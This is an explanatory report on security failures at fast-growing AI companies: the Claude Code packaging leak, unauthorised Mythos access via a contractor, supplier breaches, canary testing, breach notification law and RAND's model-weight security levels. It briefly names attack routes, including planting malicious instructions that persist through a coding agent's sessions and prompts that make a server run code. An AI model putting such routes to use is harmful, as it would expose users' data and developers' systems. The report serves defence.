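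The release exposed no customer data or credentials, according to Anthropic, and it did not include model weights. The company called it "a release packaging issue caused by human error, not a security breach". Nobody broke in, but the code lost its secrecy much as it would have in a theft. Nolan considered the leak potentially more damaging than the one from the website, because competitors could study how a popular product works. The security firm Straiker warned that attackers could also study how Claude Code handles long sessions and write malicious instructions that persist through them.

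### Whether anyone skipped the release checks

Roy Paz, a researcher at the security firm LayerX, told Fortune that someone had apparently taken a shortcut around the normal release safeguards. He said large companies usually require several checks before code goes out, "like a vault requiring several keys to open". Anthropic replied that nobody had bypassed its normal safeguards.

Anthropic's answer is not very reassuring. If an employee skipped the checks, the company can prevent a repeat by making it impossible to publish without them. If nobody did, the safeguards either did not cover the package's contents or failed to catch half a million lines of confidential code, and other releases would have had the same gap. Paz said that the process "wasn't in place", which fits a gap in the safeguards better than his own suggestion of a shortcut. Anthropic's release records should show which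 explanation is right.

According to Nolan, an early version of Claude Code exposed its original code in a similar way in February 2025 and showed how the tool connected to Anthropic's internal systems. Anthropic removed the software and took down the public code. This first leak came a year before Claude's surge, so the surge cannot have caused it, and the second leak could have happened without the surge too. Anthropic also had 13 months between the leaks to add a check.

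Growth can still make such mistakes more frequent if it leads a company to release more often. Suppose one release in 1,000 contains a file that should have been left out. A company would expect such a mistake about every 19 years if it released weekly, and about every 2.7 years if it released daily.

### Inspecting the finished package

An engineer who reviews code changes will not see a source map, because the build program creates it afterwards. The company therefore has to examine the package that customers will receive.

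1. Keep a list of the files that may go into the package, and have the release program reject everything else, just as a safe log drops every field that is not on its list.
2. Unpack the finished package in an empty folder and compare its contents and size with the previous version. At 40 characters a line, 512,000 lines of code add about 20 megabytes, which should be hard to overlook.
3. Search the unpacked files for source maps, keys, internal addresses and the names of unreleased products. Engineers can also put a marker phrase in the comments of confidential code. If the build removes comments, the phrase appears in the package only when original code has slipped in.
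4. Let only the release program publish, and only after these checks have passed. An engineer with an urgent repair at midnight should have to use it too.
5. Download the package from the public registry straight after release and repeat the checks. If something is wrong, withdraw it at once and assume that someone has a copy.

A program can do all this in minutes, so a surge is no reason to skip it. It will not catch every danger, because installing a package often downloads other people's libraries as well. For about three hours on 31 March, people who installed or updated Claude Code through npm may also have received a malicious version of Axios, a free library for sending web requests. The Hacker News advised them to go back to a safe version and replace all their credentials. A developer can reduce this risk by specifying the exact version it has tested of each library.

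Criminals also used the leak as bait. The security firm Zscaler found a GitHub page that offered the leaked code but installed Vidar, which steals data, and software that routes other people's traffic through the victim's computer.

Anyone who tried to build the real leaked code also risked installing a stranger's package. The code referred to internal packages by name, and npm would supply whatever had been uploaded under those names. Five of those names soon appeared in the registry as empty packages. The Hacker News first reported this as preparation for an attack, then added that Anthropic itself seemed to have reserved the names. A company can reserve the names of its internal packages before any leak, just as it can register misspellings of its product.

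### The unauthorised use of Mythos

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, the model described in the leaked draft. In tests it had found thousands of previously unknown software flaws, and it could write programs to exploit them, so Anthropic withheld it from general release. Anthropic gave access to eleven outside launch partners and around 40 other organisations so that they could repair their software before attackers had anything comparable.

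Two weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos, Bloomberg reported that a small group had been using the model without permission since the day of the announcement. According to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* (2026), they belonged to a private Discord channel whose members collect information about unreleased models. They showed Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration, which is good evidence that the access was real. Someone who worked for an Anthropic contractor had apparently helped, and the group had guessed where to find the model from what it knew of Anthropic's habits.

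Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access "through one of our third-party vendor environments". It had no evidence that the access had affected its core systems or extended beyond that vendor. The group reportedly acted out of curiosity and had not used the model for cyberattacks. Using the model did not give the group the model's weights, so the loss was far smaller than if they had been stolen.

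The group still had access when Bloomberg published its report, two weeks after the announcement. Either nobody had been checking the model's users against those authorised to use it, or the checks had missed the group. A company that restricts a model to about 50 organisations can run that check every day. A statement that there is no evidence of wider access carries limited weight at the start of an investigation.

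Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos*, reported that David Lindner, the security chief of Contrast Security, said a leak "was bound to happen" because thousands of people probably had access at the companies Anthropic had chosen. A simple calculation supports him: if 2,000 people have access and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of letting an outsider in, there is about an 86% chance that at least one will. Lindner also concluded that China must already have the model. That is possible, since a state has more resources than a group of hobbyists, but he offered no evidence.

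The group reportedly gained access through a contractor rather than a selected partner, so a shorter list of partners would not have kept it out. The Next Web described the incident as a failure of the supplier's security as much as of Anthropic's control over the model, because Anthropic's safeguards did not cover the supplier's systems.

### How one company's leak helps an intruder at another

According to Quiroz-Gutierrez's summary of the Bloomberg report, the group got some of its knowledge of Anthropic's past practices from data that hackers had earlier taken from Mercor, an AI training startup. The Next Web's summary attributes the guess to the group's familiarity with Anthropic's conventions and does not mention Mercor, so the connection is tentative.

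It is still plausible. A firm that helps to train or test models may need to know what a project is called, where its staff should log in and whom to ask for help. None of these details is a credential, but an intruder can use them to find a system or pose convincingly as a colleague. After a supplier's breach, a developer will usually replace passwords and keys but is much less likely to rename its systems, so a stolen naming pattern can remain useful for years. Anthropic's own leaks may have had a similar effect. The draft on its website made the name Mythos public before the announcement, and Paz warned that the Claude Code files could reveal internal APIs and processes. It is not known whether the Discord group used either.

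A growing company takes on more suppliers because it can sign a contract faster than it can hire. If its users double in a month, it may rent computing power from another cloud provider, hire an outside firm to answer support requests and bring in contractors to grade the model's answers. Marketing staff subscribe to tools for the website and measuring how people use the product. Each supplier receives data, an account or both, and reviewing its security properly can take longer than the company is willing to wait.

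If each supplier has a 2% chance of being breached in a given year, a company with 10 suppliers has an 18% chance that at least one is breached, and a company with 50 has a 64% chance. This calculation assumes that breaches are independent, but suppliers often depend on the same cloud providers and software, so several may be breached at once.

Read and McCarthy (2026), in *“Black October” for AI Developer Platforms*, reported for Wiz that at least nine platforms on which programmers build or run AI software disclosed security incidents in October 2026. They added three more in early November. They found no single flaw that linked the cases, but the attackers repeatedly searched for stored credentials, especially ones that gave access to AI models. Three of the companies saw signs that the attackers had used many AI agents at once. One platform, Zeabur, announced that it would shut down because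 of its breach.

Thieves want these credentials because they can resell access to expensive models and leave the owner to pay. Greig (2026) reports in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* that Google's security teams saw fraudulent charges of more than $100,000 in a day at some organisations, and totals of up to $1 million.

Stolen keys also let harm spread quickly from a supplier to its customers. Wiz traced two of them to one of the breached platforms. Within 30 minutes of the reported theft, someone had tested both in a one-minute sweep of keys from several organisations. For days afterwards, the thief made only enough calls to check that the keys still worked. Then one key was used to make about 800,000 calls in 30 hours before its owner stopped them. A supplier that takes a week to notify its customers is far too slow to prevent such misuse.

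### Mixpanel and OpenAI

A supplier that never handles chats or models can still lose information about an AI company's customers. OpenAI used Mixpanel, a web analytics firm, to study how programmers used its API website. Mixpanel detected an intrusion on 8 November 2025 and found that the attackers had got in with a deceptive text message, according to SiliconANGLE's *Mixpanel breach compromises some OpenAI API users’ account data* (2025).

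The breach exposed account information. OpenAI's *What to know about a recent Mixpanel security incident*, published on 26 November 2025, originally described the people affected as API users. On 19 December OpenAI added that they included a limited number of ChatGPT users who had sent requests to its help centre or logged in to the API website. It said it had identified and notified everyone at the same time, so the correction changed only the public description. Still, someone who had asked for help with ChatGPT had little reason to expect an analytics firm to hold their details.

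The Mixpanel incident could have happened without sudden growth at OpenAI, and nothing suggests that growth caused it. It matters for a company in a surge because analytics tools are easy to add to a website and then forget. Mixpanel needed to know which pages people opened and in what order. It also needed to recognise returning visitors to count them, but a random number for each account would have been enough. OpenAI could have kept the list matching numbers to names on its own systems, and anyone who stole data from Mixpanel would then have learned much less about individuals.

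### Fireworks and Notion

Fireworks AI runs AI models for other companies and has more than 10,000 customers. It was founded in 2022 and grew quickly, announcing in July 2026 that its annual recurring revenue had reached $1 billion (Fireworks, 2026). On 6 October, it discovered a breach in which criminals had taken billing information and credentials from a limited number of customer accounts.

On 23 October attackers hit the cloud provider that hosted Fireworks' development machines. The next day they used the provider to reach those machines and ran their own program on them. Greig reported that they obtained internal data, invoices and customers' datasets. Cornelißen (2026), in *Notion-AI-Chats beim Fireworks-Angriff erbeutet*, adds that they obtained incomplete model weights belonging to some customers.

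Notion, which makes software for notes and shared documents, was one of the affected customers. It used Fireworks to run some of the models in its product and to categorise users' AI chats for Insights, a feature that showed organisations how their staff used AI. Notion's *Fireworks AI incident* (2026) gives the following sequence of events.

| Date (2026) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2 November, evening | Fireworks tells Notion that intruders accessed a small set of data, which turns out to be artificial test data |
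| 3 November, morning | Notion has disconnected its systems from Fireworks |
| 4 November | Notion deletes all its data at Fireworks |
| 6 November | Fireworks warns that the intruders may also have accessed customer data |
| 8 November | Fireworks confirms which data was affected |
| 9 November | Notion contacts the affected customers |

The final dataset included transcripts of chats with Notion's AI. Fewer than 1% of Notion's workspaces, the shared areas where customers keep their documents, were affected. In most cases the transcripts had no label showing who had written them or where, though Cornelißen noted that the text could contain names. According to Gonzales (2026), in *Notion Breach Fallout*, Notion advised affected customers to treat the data as exposed and replace any credentials they had entered, and by 17 November it had reported exposed API keys for other companies' services.

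Notion disconnected Fireworks overnight, when it had been told only about test data. This was the right decision, but it couldn't recover what the intruders had already taken. Notion had expected Fireworks to hold nothing worth stealing. Cornelißen reports that Fireworks had promised by contract not to keep Notion's data, and quotes Notion as finding that "data was retained from the Fireworks endpoints that we used". Fireworks said in an update that its service for running models keeps no data by default and was not affected. Both statements could be true if Notion's classification work used a different part of the system or different settings.

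Neither company has published enough detail to settle this. For other customers of such services, Cornelißen makes the practical point that a promise to keep no data is a contract term and does not physically prevent anyone from storing the data.

### Testing suppliers with fake secrets

A customer that cannot see inside a supplier's systems can still check for leaks by sending fake secrets and watching for anyone using them. According to a summary in *Researchers fed AI 2 million secrets. Strangers used them* (BagheeraAltered, 2026), HD Moore of the security firm Dragos ran such a test between July and November 2026, sending about two million prompts to widely used AI services. Each prompt contained unique web addresses and fake credentials, which security researchers call canaries. Canaries have no legitimate use, so if someone tries one, a person or program has read the prompt and acted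 on its contents. Because each canary appears in only one prompt, Dragos could tell which prompt had leaked and when that prompt was sent.

Outsiders opened some of the addresses and tried some of the credentials, which appeared to be for accounts at Amazon's cloud service. Moore (2026), in *Three breaches, endless leaks*, reports three breaches at providers, theft of prompts, and services that ignored a setting meant to stop them from keeping data. KBY Technologies' *Dragos Canary Prompts Found Theft at Three AI Providers* (2026) adds that OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests to many providers of AI models, removed three of those providers.

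A login attempt with a canary credential is stronger evidence of a leak than a visit to a canary web address. A provider's safety scanner or a model that can browse might open an unfamiliar address, but a login attempt with a stolen credential is much harder to explain innocently. Even a login attempt shows only that the prompt leaked somewhere along its route. If the request passed through a marketplace, a provider and the provider's cloud host, investigators still have to find out which of them leaked it.

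A prompt may have been stolen even if nobody uses the fake key in it, because a thief may keep the prompt for months, overlook the key or recognise it as a trap. The two million prompts are the number of attempts, so they do not show what share of ordinary prompts leak. The study does show that some prompts reach strangers despite a no-retention setting, which makes Notion's experience look less like an isolated accident.

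An AI company can put a different fake key in the data it sends to each supplier and in each contractor's workspace, and set an alarm that goes off when anyone tries one. The key that sets off the alarm shows where the data was stolen from and, if the company adds new keys every week, the earliest possible date of the theft. The person who receives the alarm must know how to disconnect that supplier, including at a weekend.

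### Narrower access for suppliers and contractors

A contractor's account should give access only to what the current task requires. Someone hired for four weeks to grade one model's answers needs access only to that model, from a computer the company can check, for those four weeks. After that, the account should stop working unless a named employee renews it.

Automatic expiry of accounts matters most when many people come and go. A company that has 500 contractors at a time, each staying three months, has about 2,000 departures a year. If managers forget to close 2% of the accounts, 40 former contractors can still log in at the end of the year. Expiry dates sometimes lock out a person who is still working, but a manager can correct that in minutes.

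The Mythos case also shows the need for a separate permission check for each model. The system should refuse a request if the account does not have permission to use that particular model, even if the account is genuine and the address is correct. Someone who guesses the address then gains nothing. Random addresses and project names are a useful second layer of protection because, unlike names that follow the pattern of older systems, they cannot be predicted from data stolen from a supplier. They should not be the only protection, since they annoy engineers, who have to look them up.

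Companies also give suppliers' software access to their systems, and that access tends to last. Between 14 and 26 October 2026, an intruder used credentials from a cloud account associated with Qubole, a data-processing company, to enter the cloud accounts of several of its customers. *Trusted by Default* (Morrow, Johnstone and Read, 2026) reports that the customers had earlier set up their accounts to trust Qubole's. The intruder copied settings and secrets, opened stored files and tested other credentials they found. A company should list every outside account that its systems trust, remove those it no longer uses and limit the rest to the files they need. During a surge, a company adds more of these accounts, and few of its busy staff think to remove any.

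Keys can carry limits on where they work, how much they can spend and when they expire. The two stolen keys that Wiz traced had mostly been used from the supplier's servers, but the thief first tried them from a home internet address. A rule that accepted each key only from the supplier's addresses would have blocked that test. A spending limit would have restricted the heavy use that followed. A key that expires after a day is safer than a permanent one, but expiry alone would not have stopped someone who tried it within half an hour.

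Each of these controls leaves something uncovered.

| Control | Incident it could have prevented or limited | What it would not stop |
|---|---|---|
| Storage that is private by default | Anthropic's unpublished files | An employee choosing the wrong setting on purpose |
| Inspecting the finished package | The Claude Code source map | Tampering with a library that the installer downloads later |
| Permission checks for each model | Unauthorised use of Mythos | An approved user sharing an account |
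| Keys that work only from a supplier's servers | Misuse of keys stolen in October 2026 | An intruder who runs programs on those servers |
| Random numbers in place of names | The Mixpanel breach | Leaks of text that identifies its writer |

The most dependable way to protect data is not to send it. A developer's own systems can find and remove passwords and keys from chats before a supplier receives the text. For a feature that shows broad patterns of use, sending the supplier one chat in 100 to classify may be enough. For an organisation with 50,000 chats a month, that sample would contain 500 chats, enough to estimate the share about programming to within about four percentage points. A breach would expose 1% as many conversations as if the developer had sent them all. Small teams would get poor statistics, so the developer may have to classify their chats on its own servers or leave the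 feature out.

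## Responding to a failure and telling those affected

After a supplier warned it, Notion disconnected Fireworks within a night and told its affected customers a week later. A company in a surge may instead learn of a failure from a stranger's late-night message, and what its staff do in the next few hours can determine how much they ever find out about it.

### The order of work

1. Confirm the report. Someone repeats the reporter's test from outside the company's network and writes down the time, because a legal deadline may run from that moment.
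2. Close the hole. Blocking the address at the firewall or switching off the feature is better than deleting the server, which would destroy the records on it.
3. Keep the evidence. Copy the disk and the connection records, and stop any program that deletes old records. Many cloud services add servers at busy hours and delete them afterwards, so during a surge the evidence may last only until the evening.
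4. Replace every credential that outsiders could have reached.
5. Work out who was affected, and what strangers could have learned about each person.
6. Notify the authorities and those people.
7. Publish the cause, once the same fault is closed everywhere else in the company's systems.

The steps overlap in practice. A company cannot wait for a complete count before notifying those affected, because the count may take weeks. Fireworks' first warning to Notion was incomplete, but Notion could act on it.

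### Finding out whether anyone got in

Closing an exposed database prevents further access, but the company still has to find out whether anyone got in earlier. OECD's *DeepSeek AI Data Breach Exposes Sensitive Information* (2025) classes the DeepSeek case as a "realized security breach" but notes that it is unclear whether anyone accessed or stole the data. Several kinds of records can help a company determine this.

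| Record | Question it can answer | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Network records from the firewall or cloud provider | Who connected, when, and how much data left | Do not show what the data was |
| Database query records | Which tables someone read or changed | An intruder with full control can delete them |
| Records of changes to settings | When the hole opened | May miss a change that an engineer made by hand |
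| Records of logins and key use | Whether anyone used a stolen credential | Another company may hold them |
| Records of which account received which data | Which users saw other people's data | Expensive to keep for every request |

The amount of data that left the network is often the most useful clue to whether someone copied a table. A table of a million one-kilobyte log entries is about a gigabyte, while a list of table names is a few kilobytes at most. If a company's network records show a few kilobytes going to a researcher's address and nothing to any other outsider, the company has good reason to think nobody copied the table.

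Network records contain no chats, so a company can keep them for a year without creating another store of sensitive text. If it keeps them for only a week and a vulnerability was open for three, it can never rule out that someone exploited it during the first two weeks.

Nobody had broken in to cause the ChatGPT mix-up of March 2023, so OpenAI needed records of what each user had been shown. It compared several sources of data to identify the affected subscribers and used a program to search its logs and check that messages were available only to the right users. It also improved its logging to detect such mix-ups, which suggests that the earlier logs had not recorded them directly. OpenAI could still count the affected people in each country.

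### When a stranger reports a fault

A researcher who finds a flaw normally tells the company privately, gives it time to fix the problem and then publishes. For flaws in software that customers have to update, 90 days is a common limit. A company can close an exposed database in minutes, so a researcher has little reason to wait months before publishing.

Wiz at first did not know how to contact DeepSeek, which reportedly had no public relations staff. According to Silicon UK's *Sensitive DeepSeek Data Exposed Online*, Wiz sent details of the exposed database to every DeepSeek email address and LinkedIn profile it could find. Nobody replied, but DeepSeek closed the database within half an hour. Wiz reached Moltbook's maintainer through a direct message on X.

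Both attempts worked, partly by luck. A stranger's message claiming that a company's database is open looks a lot like a scam, and during a surge it arrives among thousands of complaints about failed logins. Writing to every address also reveals where the flaw is to people who don't need to know, and any of them might forward the message. Because DeepSeek never answered, Wiz could not ask whether the company had found the other places where the same flaw might exist.

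A company can publish an address for security reports at almost no cost. An internet standard published in 2022 describes a small text file called security.txt, which sits at a fixed place on the company's website and lists the address and an expiry date. The address should reach someone who is on duty at night and can close a port without asking permission. A written promise not to sue researchers who stop once they have confirmed a fault also helps, since an individual without an employer's lawyers may otherwise stay silent or go to a journalist first.

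### How much companies disclosed

| Failure | What the company said about the cause | What it said about the scale |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, mixed-up chats and payment details, 2023 | Step-by-step technical account within the week | 1.2% of active subscribers, without a total |
| Notion, chats taken from Fireworks, 2026 | Dated sequence of events | Fewer than 1% of workspaces |
| Google Cloud, misdirected answers, 2025 | Named the faulty part and the affected models | "Limited", without a figure |
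| Anthropic, unpublished files, 2026 | Human error in the settings of an outside tool | No customer data involved |
| xAI, Grok chats in search results, 2025 | No reply to Forbes | Nothing |
| DeepSeek, open database, 2025 | Apparently nothing | Apparently nothing |

OpenAI's account had gaps, but engineers elsewhere could use it to check whether their own services used the same library. DeepSeek's users learned of the database from Wiz, which had looked at only part of it, and they could not tell whether their own chats were in the table. Silicon UK reported that the prompts Wiz viewed were in Chinese, though others might have been in other languages.

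Staying silent about a failure may not protect a company from regulators, even though publicity can prompt an investigation. Press reports of the ChatGPT leak, which OpenAI then confirmed, led Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, to open its investigation. But DeepSeek refused to explain and still received an order from the Garante, which cited its lack of cooperation. Outsiders can also publicize a failure without the company's help, as Wiz did with DeepSeek.

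### The 72-hour duty in EU law

Article 33 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, requires a company to report a personal data breach to the authorities without undue delay and, where feasible, within 72 hours of becoming aware of it. This includes accidental disclosure as well as theft, so the ChatGPT mix-up counted as a breach even though no attack caused it.

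The duty to report a breach falls on the company that decides why and how to use the data. A supplier must tell that company about a breach without undue delay. Companies outside the EU are also covered if they offer services to people there. According to guidance from the European Data Protection Board, a body of national authorities, the 72-hour deadline runs from when the company is reasonably certain that a breach has affected personal data. If engineers confirm a leak at 10 p.m. on Tuesday, the report is due by 10 p.m. on Friday.

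A company does not have to report a breach that is unlikely to put anyone's rights or freedoms at risk, but it must keep an internal record of it. When a report is required, the company can submit an incomplete one and add the rest in stages, and it must explain the delay if it reports late. If the risk to the people affected is high, the company must also tell them without undue delay unless an exception applies, for example because strong encryption made the data unreadable. If contacting each person would take disproportionate effort, it can make a public announcement instead.

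Deciding whether to report an open database is harder when there is no sign that anyone accessed it. A company may be able to show that the risk is low if it has good network records. Without them it cannot, and it would be wise to report the exposure.

In March 2023, OpenAI reported its leak to the Irish authority within the 72-hour deadline and assumed that Ireland would inform the others, according to *Italian DPA Fines OpenAI for GDPR Non-Compliance* (Chiara, 2025). A company with a recognised main office in the EU can deal with one lead authority. OpenAI had no such office at the time, so in the Garante's view it should have notified the authority of every country where the leak affected someone. The GDPR applies in 30 countries, and a company that expects European users can prepare a list of their reporting forms in an afternoon, so that it doesn't have to look them up during an outage.

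In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the limit to 96 hours and requiring reports only for high-risk breaches. The wider package of changes was still unsettled in June 2026, so companies should check the current rule.

### What regulators did about ChatGPT

On 30 March 2023, ten days after the leak, the Garante ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy, and OpenAI suspended ChatGPT there. The leak had prompted the inquiry, but most of the order concerned other matters, including the lack of a stated legal basis for training on personal data and the absence of age checks. On 11 April the Garante agreed to suspend the order if OpenAI met nine conditions. These covered privacy notices, ways for people to correct their data or object to its use, age checks and a public information campaign, but did not require any security repairs. The service returned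 about a month after the order.

The Garante imposed the fine in a decision dated 2 November 2024, which it published that December. Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024) divides the 15 million euros as follows.

| Reason | Amount |
|---|---|
| Legal basis for training, privacy information and age checks | €9,000,000 |
| Failing to carry out the information campaign as ordered | €5,680,000 |
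| Failing to report the leak to the Garante | €320,000 |

About 2% of the fine concerned the leak, and OpenAI received that part for failing to report it, not for the software fault. The Garante considered this violation minor. It involved at most 440 Italian users and ordinary types of data, and OpenAI had quickly taken the service offline, fixed the fault and helped repair the public library.

For a company in a surge, the Garante's answer to OpenAI's defence matters more than the size of the fine. OpenAI argued that it was a small research organisation that had not planned to run a major consumer service, and that it had improved its practices once ChatGPT grew. The Garante replied that a company must comply before it starts to process personal data, however successful the product later becomes, and that a lack of resources does not excuse violations. It treated OpenAI's decision to attend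 to the law only after its success as evidence of negligence. This is a demanding standard for a research preview, but letting companies comply later would give the earliest users the least protection.

OpenAI called the fine disproportionate and said it was nearly 20 times its Italian revenue for the period, according to Lewis Silkin's *OpenAI faces 15 million fine as the Italian Garante strikes again* (2025). The judgment of the Tribunale di Roma (2026) records that OpenAI asked the court to annul the fine or at least reduce it.

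On 18 March 2026 the court annulled the whole decision on jurisdictional grounds, which also cancelled a second information campaign that the Garante had ordered. Ireland had recognised OpenAI's Irish company as its European base on 15 February 2024, nine months before the fine, and the court held that the unfinished case should then have moved to Ireland. The Garante had argued that only continuing violations moved. Other national authorities had already sent their files to Dublin, according to PPC Land's *Italian court kills OpenAI's EUR15M fine and it wasn't even close*.

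The court did not decide whether OpenAI had broken the law. ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority’s order* (2026) expects the Irish authority to take up the allegations, including the unreported leak. As of June 2026, the 15 million euro fine no longer stood and the allegations were unresolved.

In July 2023, South Korea fined OpenAI 3.6 million won, then worth about €2,500, for failing to report the same leak within 24 hours, as Korean rules then required. The country has since extended the limit to 72 hours. The leak affected 687 Korean users, according to Asia Business Daily's *User Personal Information Leak*, so the fine came to under €4 per person, compared with about €730 per affected Italian in the annulled fine.

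The Korean authority also examined OpenAI's security and concluded that the company had not neglected the precautions generally expected. It described the bug as unknown, although a programmer had reported it publicly three days before the leak. The conclusion still seems fair, because few companies read every new report about every free library they use. Neither country penalised OpenAI for the bug that mixed up its users' data.

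### What regulators did about DeepSeek

Italy acted against DeepSeek within days of its rise. On 28 January 2025, after a complaint from a consumer organisation, the Italian data protection authority, the Garante, asked DeepSeek what data it collected and where it stored that data. DeepSeek had 20 days to answer but replied within two, saying that it did not operate in Italy, had removed its app from the stores and was not subject to the GDPR. On 30 January the Garante barred it from processing Italian users' data until it resolved the problems, according to D'Ottavio in *The Garante imposes a definitive limitation on the processing*. Italians could still reach the website, and the Garante counted this as offering the service even though DeepSeek had restricted registration because of the attacks.

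Wiz had published its findings the day before, but D'Ottavio's account of the order does not mention the open database. One ground for the order was DeepSeek's statement that it stored data in China, which the Garante considered a violation of GDPR safeguards, including the article on security. The other grounds were missing information and the company's refusal to accept that the law applied. DeepSeek complied only in part. Longo reports in *Deepseek, here's how the Privacy Guarantor wants to block it (for real)* that people who had the app could still use it and that the website remained available.

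In December 2025, Italy's competition authority closed a separate case, unrelated to security, after DeepSeek promised clearer warnings about false answers (GALA's *Transparency of information and generative artificial intelligence*).

DeepSeek was more cooperative in South Korea. It admitted that it had paid too little attention to local privacy law, accepted the data protection authority's recommendation to suspend its service, and left the country's app stores on 15 February, according to Fortune (2025). The authority's findings in April were mainly about privacy. DeepSeek had sent data to three companies in China and one in the United States without users' consent. The data included the full text of prompts, which went to Volcano, a cloud company affiliated with TikTok's owner ByteDance. DeepSeek had also given users no way to keep their prompts out of training.

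Radio Free Asia's *China's DeepSeek transferred South Korean user info overseas* (2025) gives the authority's estimate that the transfer may have affected 1.5 million users. It also gives a figure of about 50,000 daily users over a month. Since 50,000 users a day for 30 days adds up to 1.5 million, the estimate may count a daily user 30 times, and the number of different people affected was probably much lower.

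The authority recommended general security improvements and noted that DeepSeek had fixed several weaknesses reported in the foreign press, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *DeepSeek ordered to revise personal data policies, delete mishandled user information* (2025). The article does not list the weaknesses, so it is unclear whether they include the database. The app returned to Korean stores on 28 April after DeepSeek accepted some of the recommendations (Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek Resumes App Downloads in Korea After Two Months*).

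### Zoom's 90-day halt in 2020

The video-meeting company Zoom went further than any of these regulators required and stopped work on new features to fix its product. Its chief executive, Eric Yuan, wrote on 1 April 2020 that daily meeting participants had risen from about 10 million in December 2019 to more than 200 million in March, as the pandemic closed schools and offices. These figures count someone who joined five meetings in a day five times, but the growth was clearly very large.

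Reporters and researchers found a series of faults in Zoom. Strangers joined meetings that had no password, then shouted abuse or showed pornography. The iPhone app sent data to Facebook, even about people without a Facebook account. Zoom advertised end-to-end encryption, which lets only the participants decrypt a meeting, but the company held keys that could decrypt it too. The Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, found that the encryption was also weaker than Zoom had stated, and that keys for some meetings outside China came from servers in China.

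In explaining the Chinese servers, Yuan wrote that Zoom had added capacity in a hurry that February and had not fully applied its usual geographical limits. Companies seldom trace a security failure to their own growth so directly. Most of Zoom's other faults were older design choices that had attracted little attention while it was mainly a tool for businesses with their own IT departments.

In the same post of 1 April, Yuan announced that all of Zoom's engineers would work on trust, safety and privacy for 90 days. Zoom turned on passwords and waiting rooms by default for many users, strengthened its encryption, and let paying customers choose which regions their meetings passed through. It hired outside advisers, set up a council of security chiefs from other companies, and bought Keybase, a small firm with experience in encryption. Yuan answered users' questions in a weekly online session.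 Some work took longer than 90 days. End-to-end encryption reached users in October, as a preview, and a promised report on government requests for data appeared only in December.

In November 2020 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) announced a settlement with Zoom over allegations that the company had misled users about encryption since at least 2016. The FTC also alleged that Zoom had kept some recordings unencrypted for up to 60 days and had secretly installed software on Mac computers in 2018 that bypassed a browser safeguard. The settlement required Zoom to set up a security programme, check its updates for flaws and submit to outside assessments every two years. Zoom paid no fine, and two of the five commissioners voted against the settlement, partly because it gave users nothing. Zoom later agreed to pay $85 million to settle a private class action.

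### Whether an AI company could afford a halt

Zoom's business hardly suffered. Revenue in the three months to July 2020, which included most of the halt, was $663.5 million, more than four times that of a year earlier. But people confined to their homes needed video meetings, and the product already did what most of them wanted. Zoom kept growing even after Google made its rival service free to everyone that spring.

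An AI company would take a bigger risk by halting feature work, because its users can switch to a rival chatbot in a minute and rivals release better models every few months. Attention can also fade quickly. DeepSeek's daily visits fell by 40% within three days of their peak, so a company that stopped for 90 days might lose most of its new audience. But a two-week halt on new features for the website and apps would barely affect training, because the staff who train the next model are mostly not the ones who build sharing buttons and memory tools. It would also help even before anyone repaired a fault, by reducing the number of changes made to an overloaded system.

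No AI company appears to have announced a halt like Zoom's for security reasons. OpenAI took ChatGPT offline for hours in 2023, but that was for an emergency repair, and the service's weeks-long absence from Italy followed a regulator's order. The closest parallel came in December 2025, when Altman told staff to put off advertising and other projects and concentrate on improving ChatGPT after Google's models had gained ground, according to press reports of an internal memo. A leading AI company can evidently stop planned work in the middle of a race, though OpenAI did so because it thought its product was falling behind, not to improve security.

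The decision to halt is easier to make in advance, because during a surge everyone involved will have a good reason to delay. A company can write down what would trigger a halt, such as a second confirmed exposure within a month or a fault that engineers cannot explain after two days, and name the person who can order it.

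## Protecting model weights while the company grows

Some defences for model weights take years to build, whereas a company can postpone new features overnight. The company has to order special chips and build secure rooms long before a surge, so it must decide early which attackers it intends to stop.

### The five security levels

RAND (2024) interviewed 32 experts, including security staff from frontier developers and from government, and used their judgments to define five security levels (SL1 to SL5). Each level is defined by the strongest attacker that a system could probably stop. The levels are cumulative, so a company at SL3 also meets the requirements of SL1 and SL2.

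| Level | Attackers it could probably stop | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and criminals who try one attack on everybody | Logins that need more than a password; access records |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights only on servers, never on laptops; outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies and the company's own staff | Access to weights only through restricted software; two independent layers of defence |
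| SL4 | Most ordinary operations by leading state hacking groups | Hardware limits on outgoing data; four layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Storage with no connection to outside networks; eight layers |

SL4 and SL5 are meant to protect against many of the same states, but SL4 should stop their ordinary operations and SL5 their top-priority ones. A leading state can run more than 100 ordinary operations a year, but it gives top priority to only a handful. Fame may make a company one of those top priorities even if its own systems haven't changed.

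Completing RAND's list of measures for a level does not guarantee that level of security. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but not about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would keep everyone out, while others thought no defence would seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a major state. RAND judged in 2024 that no company could yet reach SL5.

### The routes to the weights

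RAND listed 38 ways to steal model weights or help someone steal them, and found real cases of most of them. The examples below are a small selection.

| Group | Routes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | Exploiting a flaw that the company has not yet patched |
| Misusing credentials | 4 | Finding a key that someone left exposed |
| Undermining the login system | 4 | Breaking its encryption |
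| Going around the main defences | 3 | Finding a second, less protected copy of the weights |
| Attacking AI software | 5 | Sending a prompt that makes the server run a program |
| Reaching isolated networks and stray signals | 3 | Measuring a machine's electromagnetic emissions |
| Entering buildings or handling machines | 7 | Leaving a rigged device in an office |
| Going through suppliers | 3 | Tampering with code that the company uses |
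| Working through people | 5 | Bribing an employee or getting a spy hired |

Strong protection against one group of attack routes does not protect against the others. A company with excellent encryption can still hire a spy, and is more likely to if it has to fill hundreds of jobs in a few months. Eight of the 38 routes are probably too difficult for criminals and amateurs but feasible for states, so a company that has only dealt with criminals may not have considered them.

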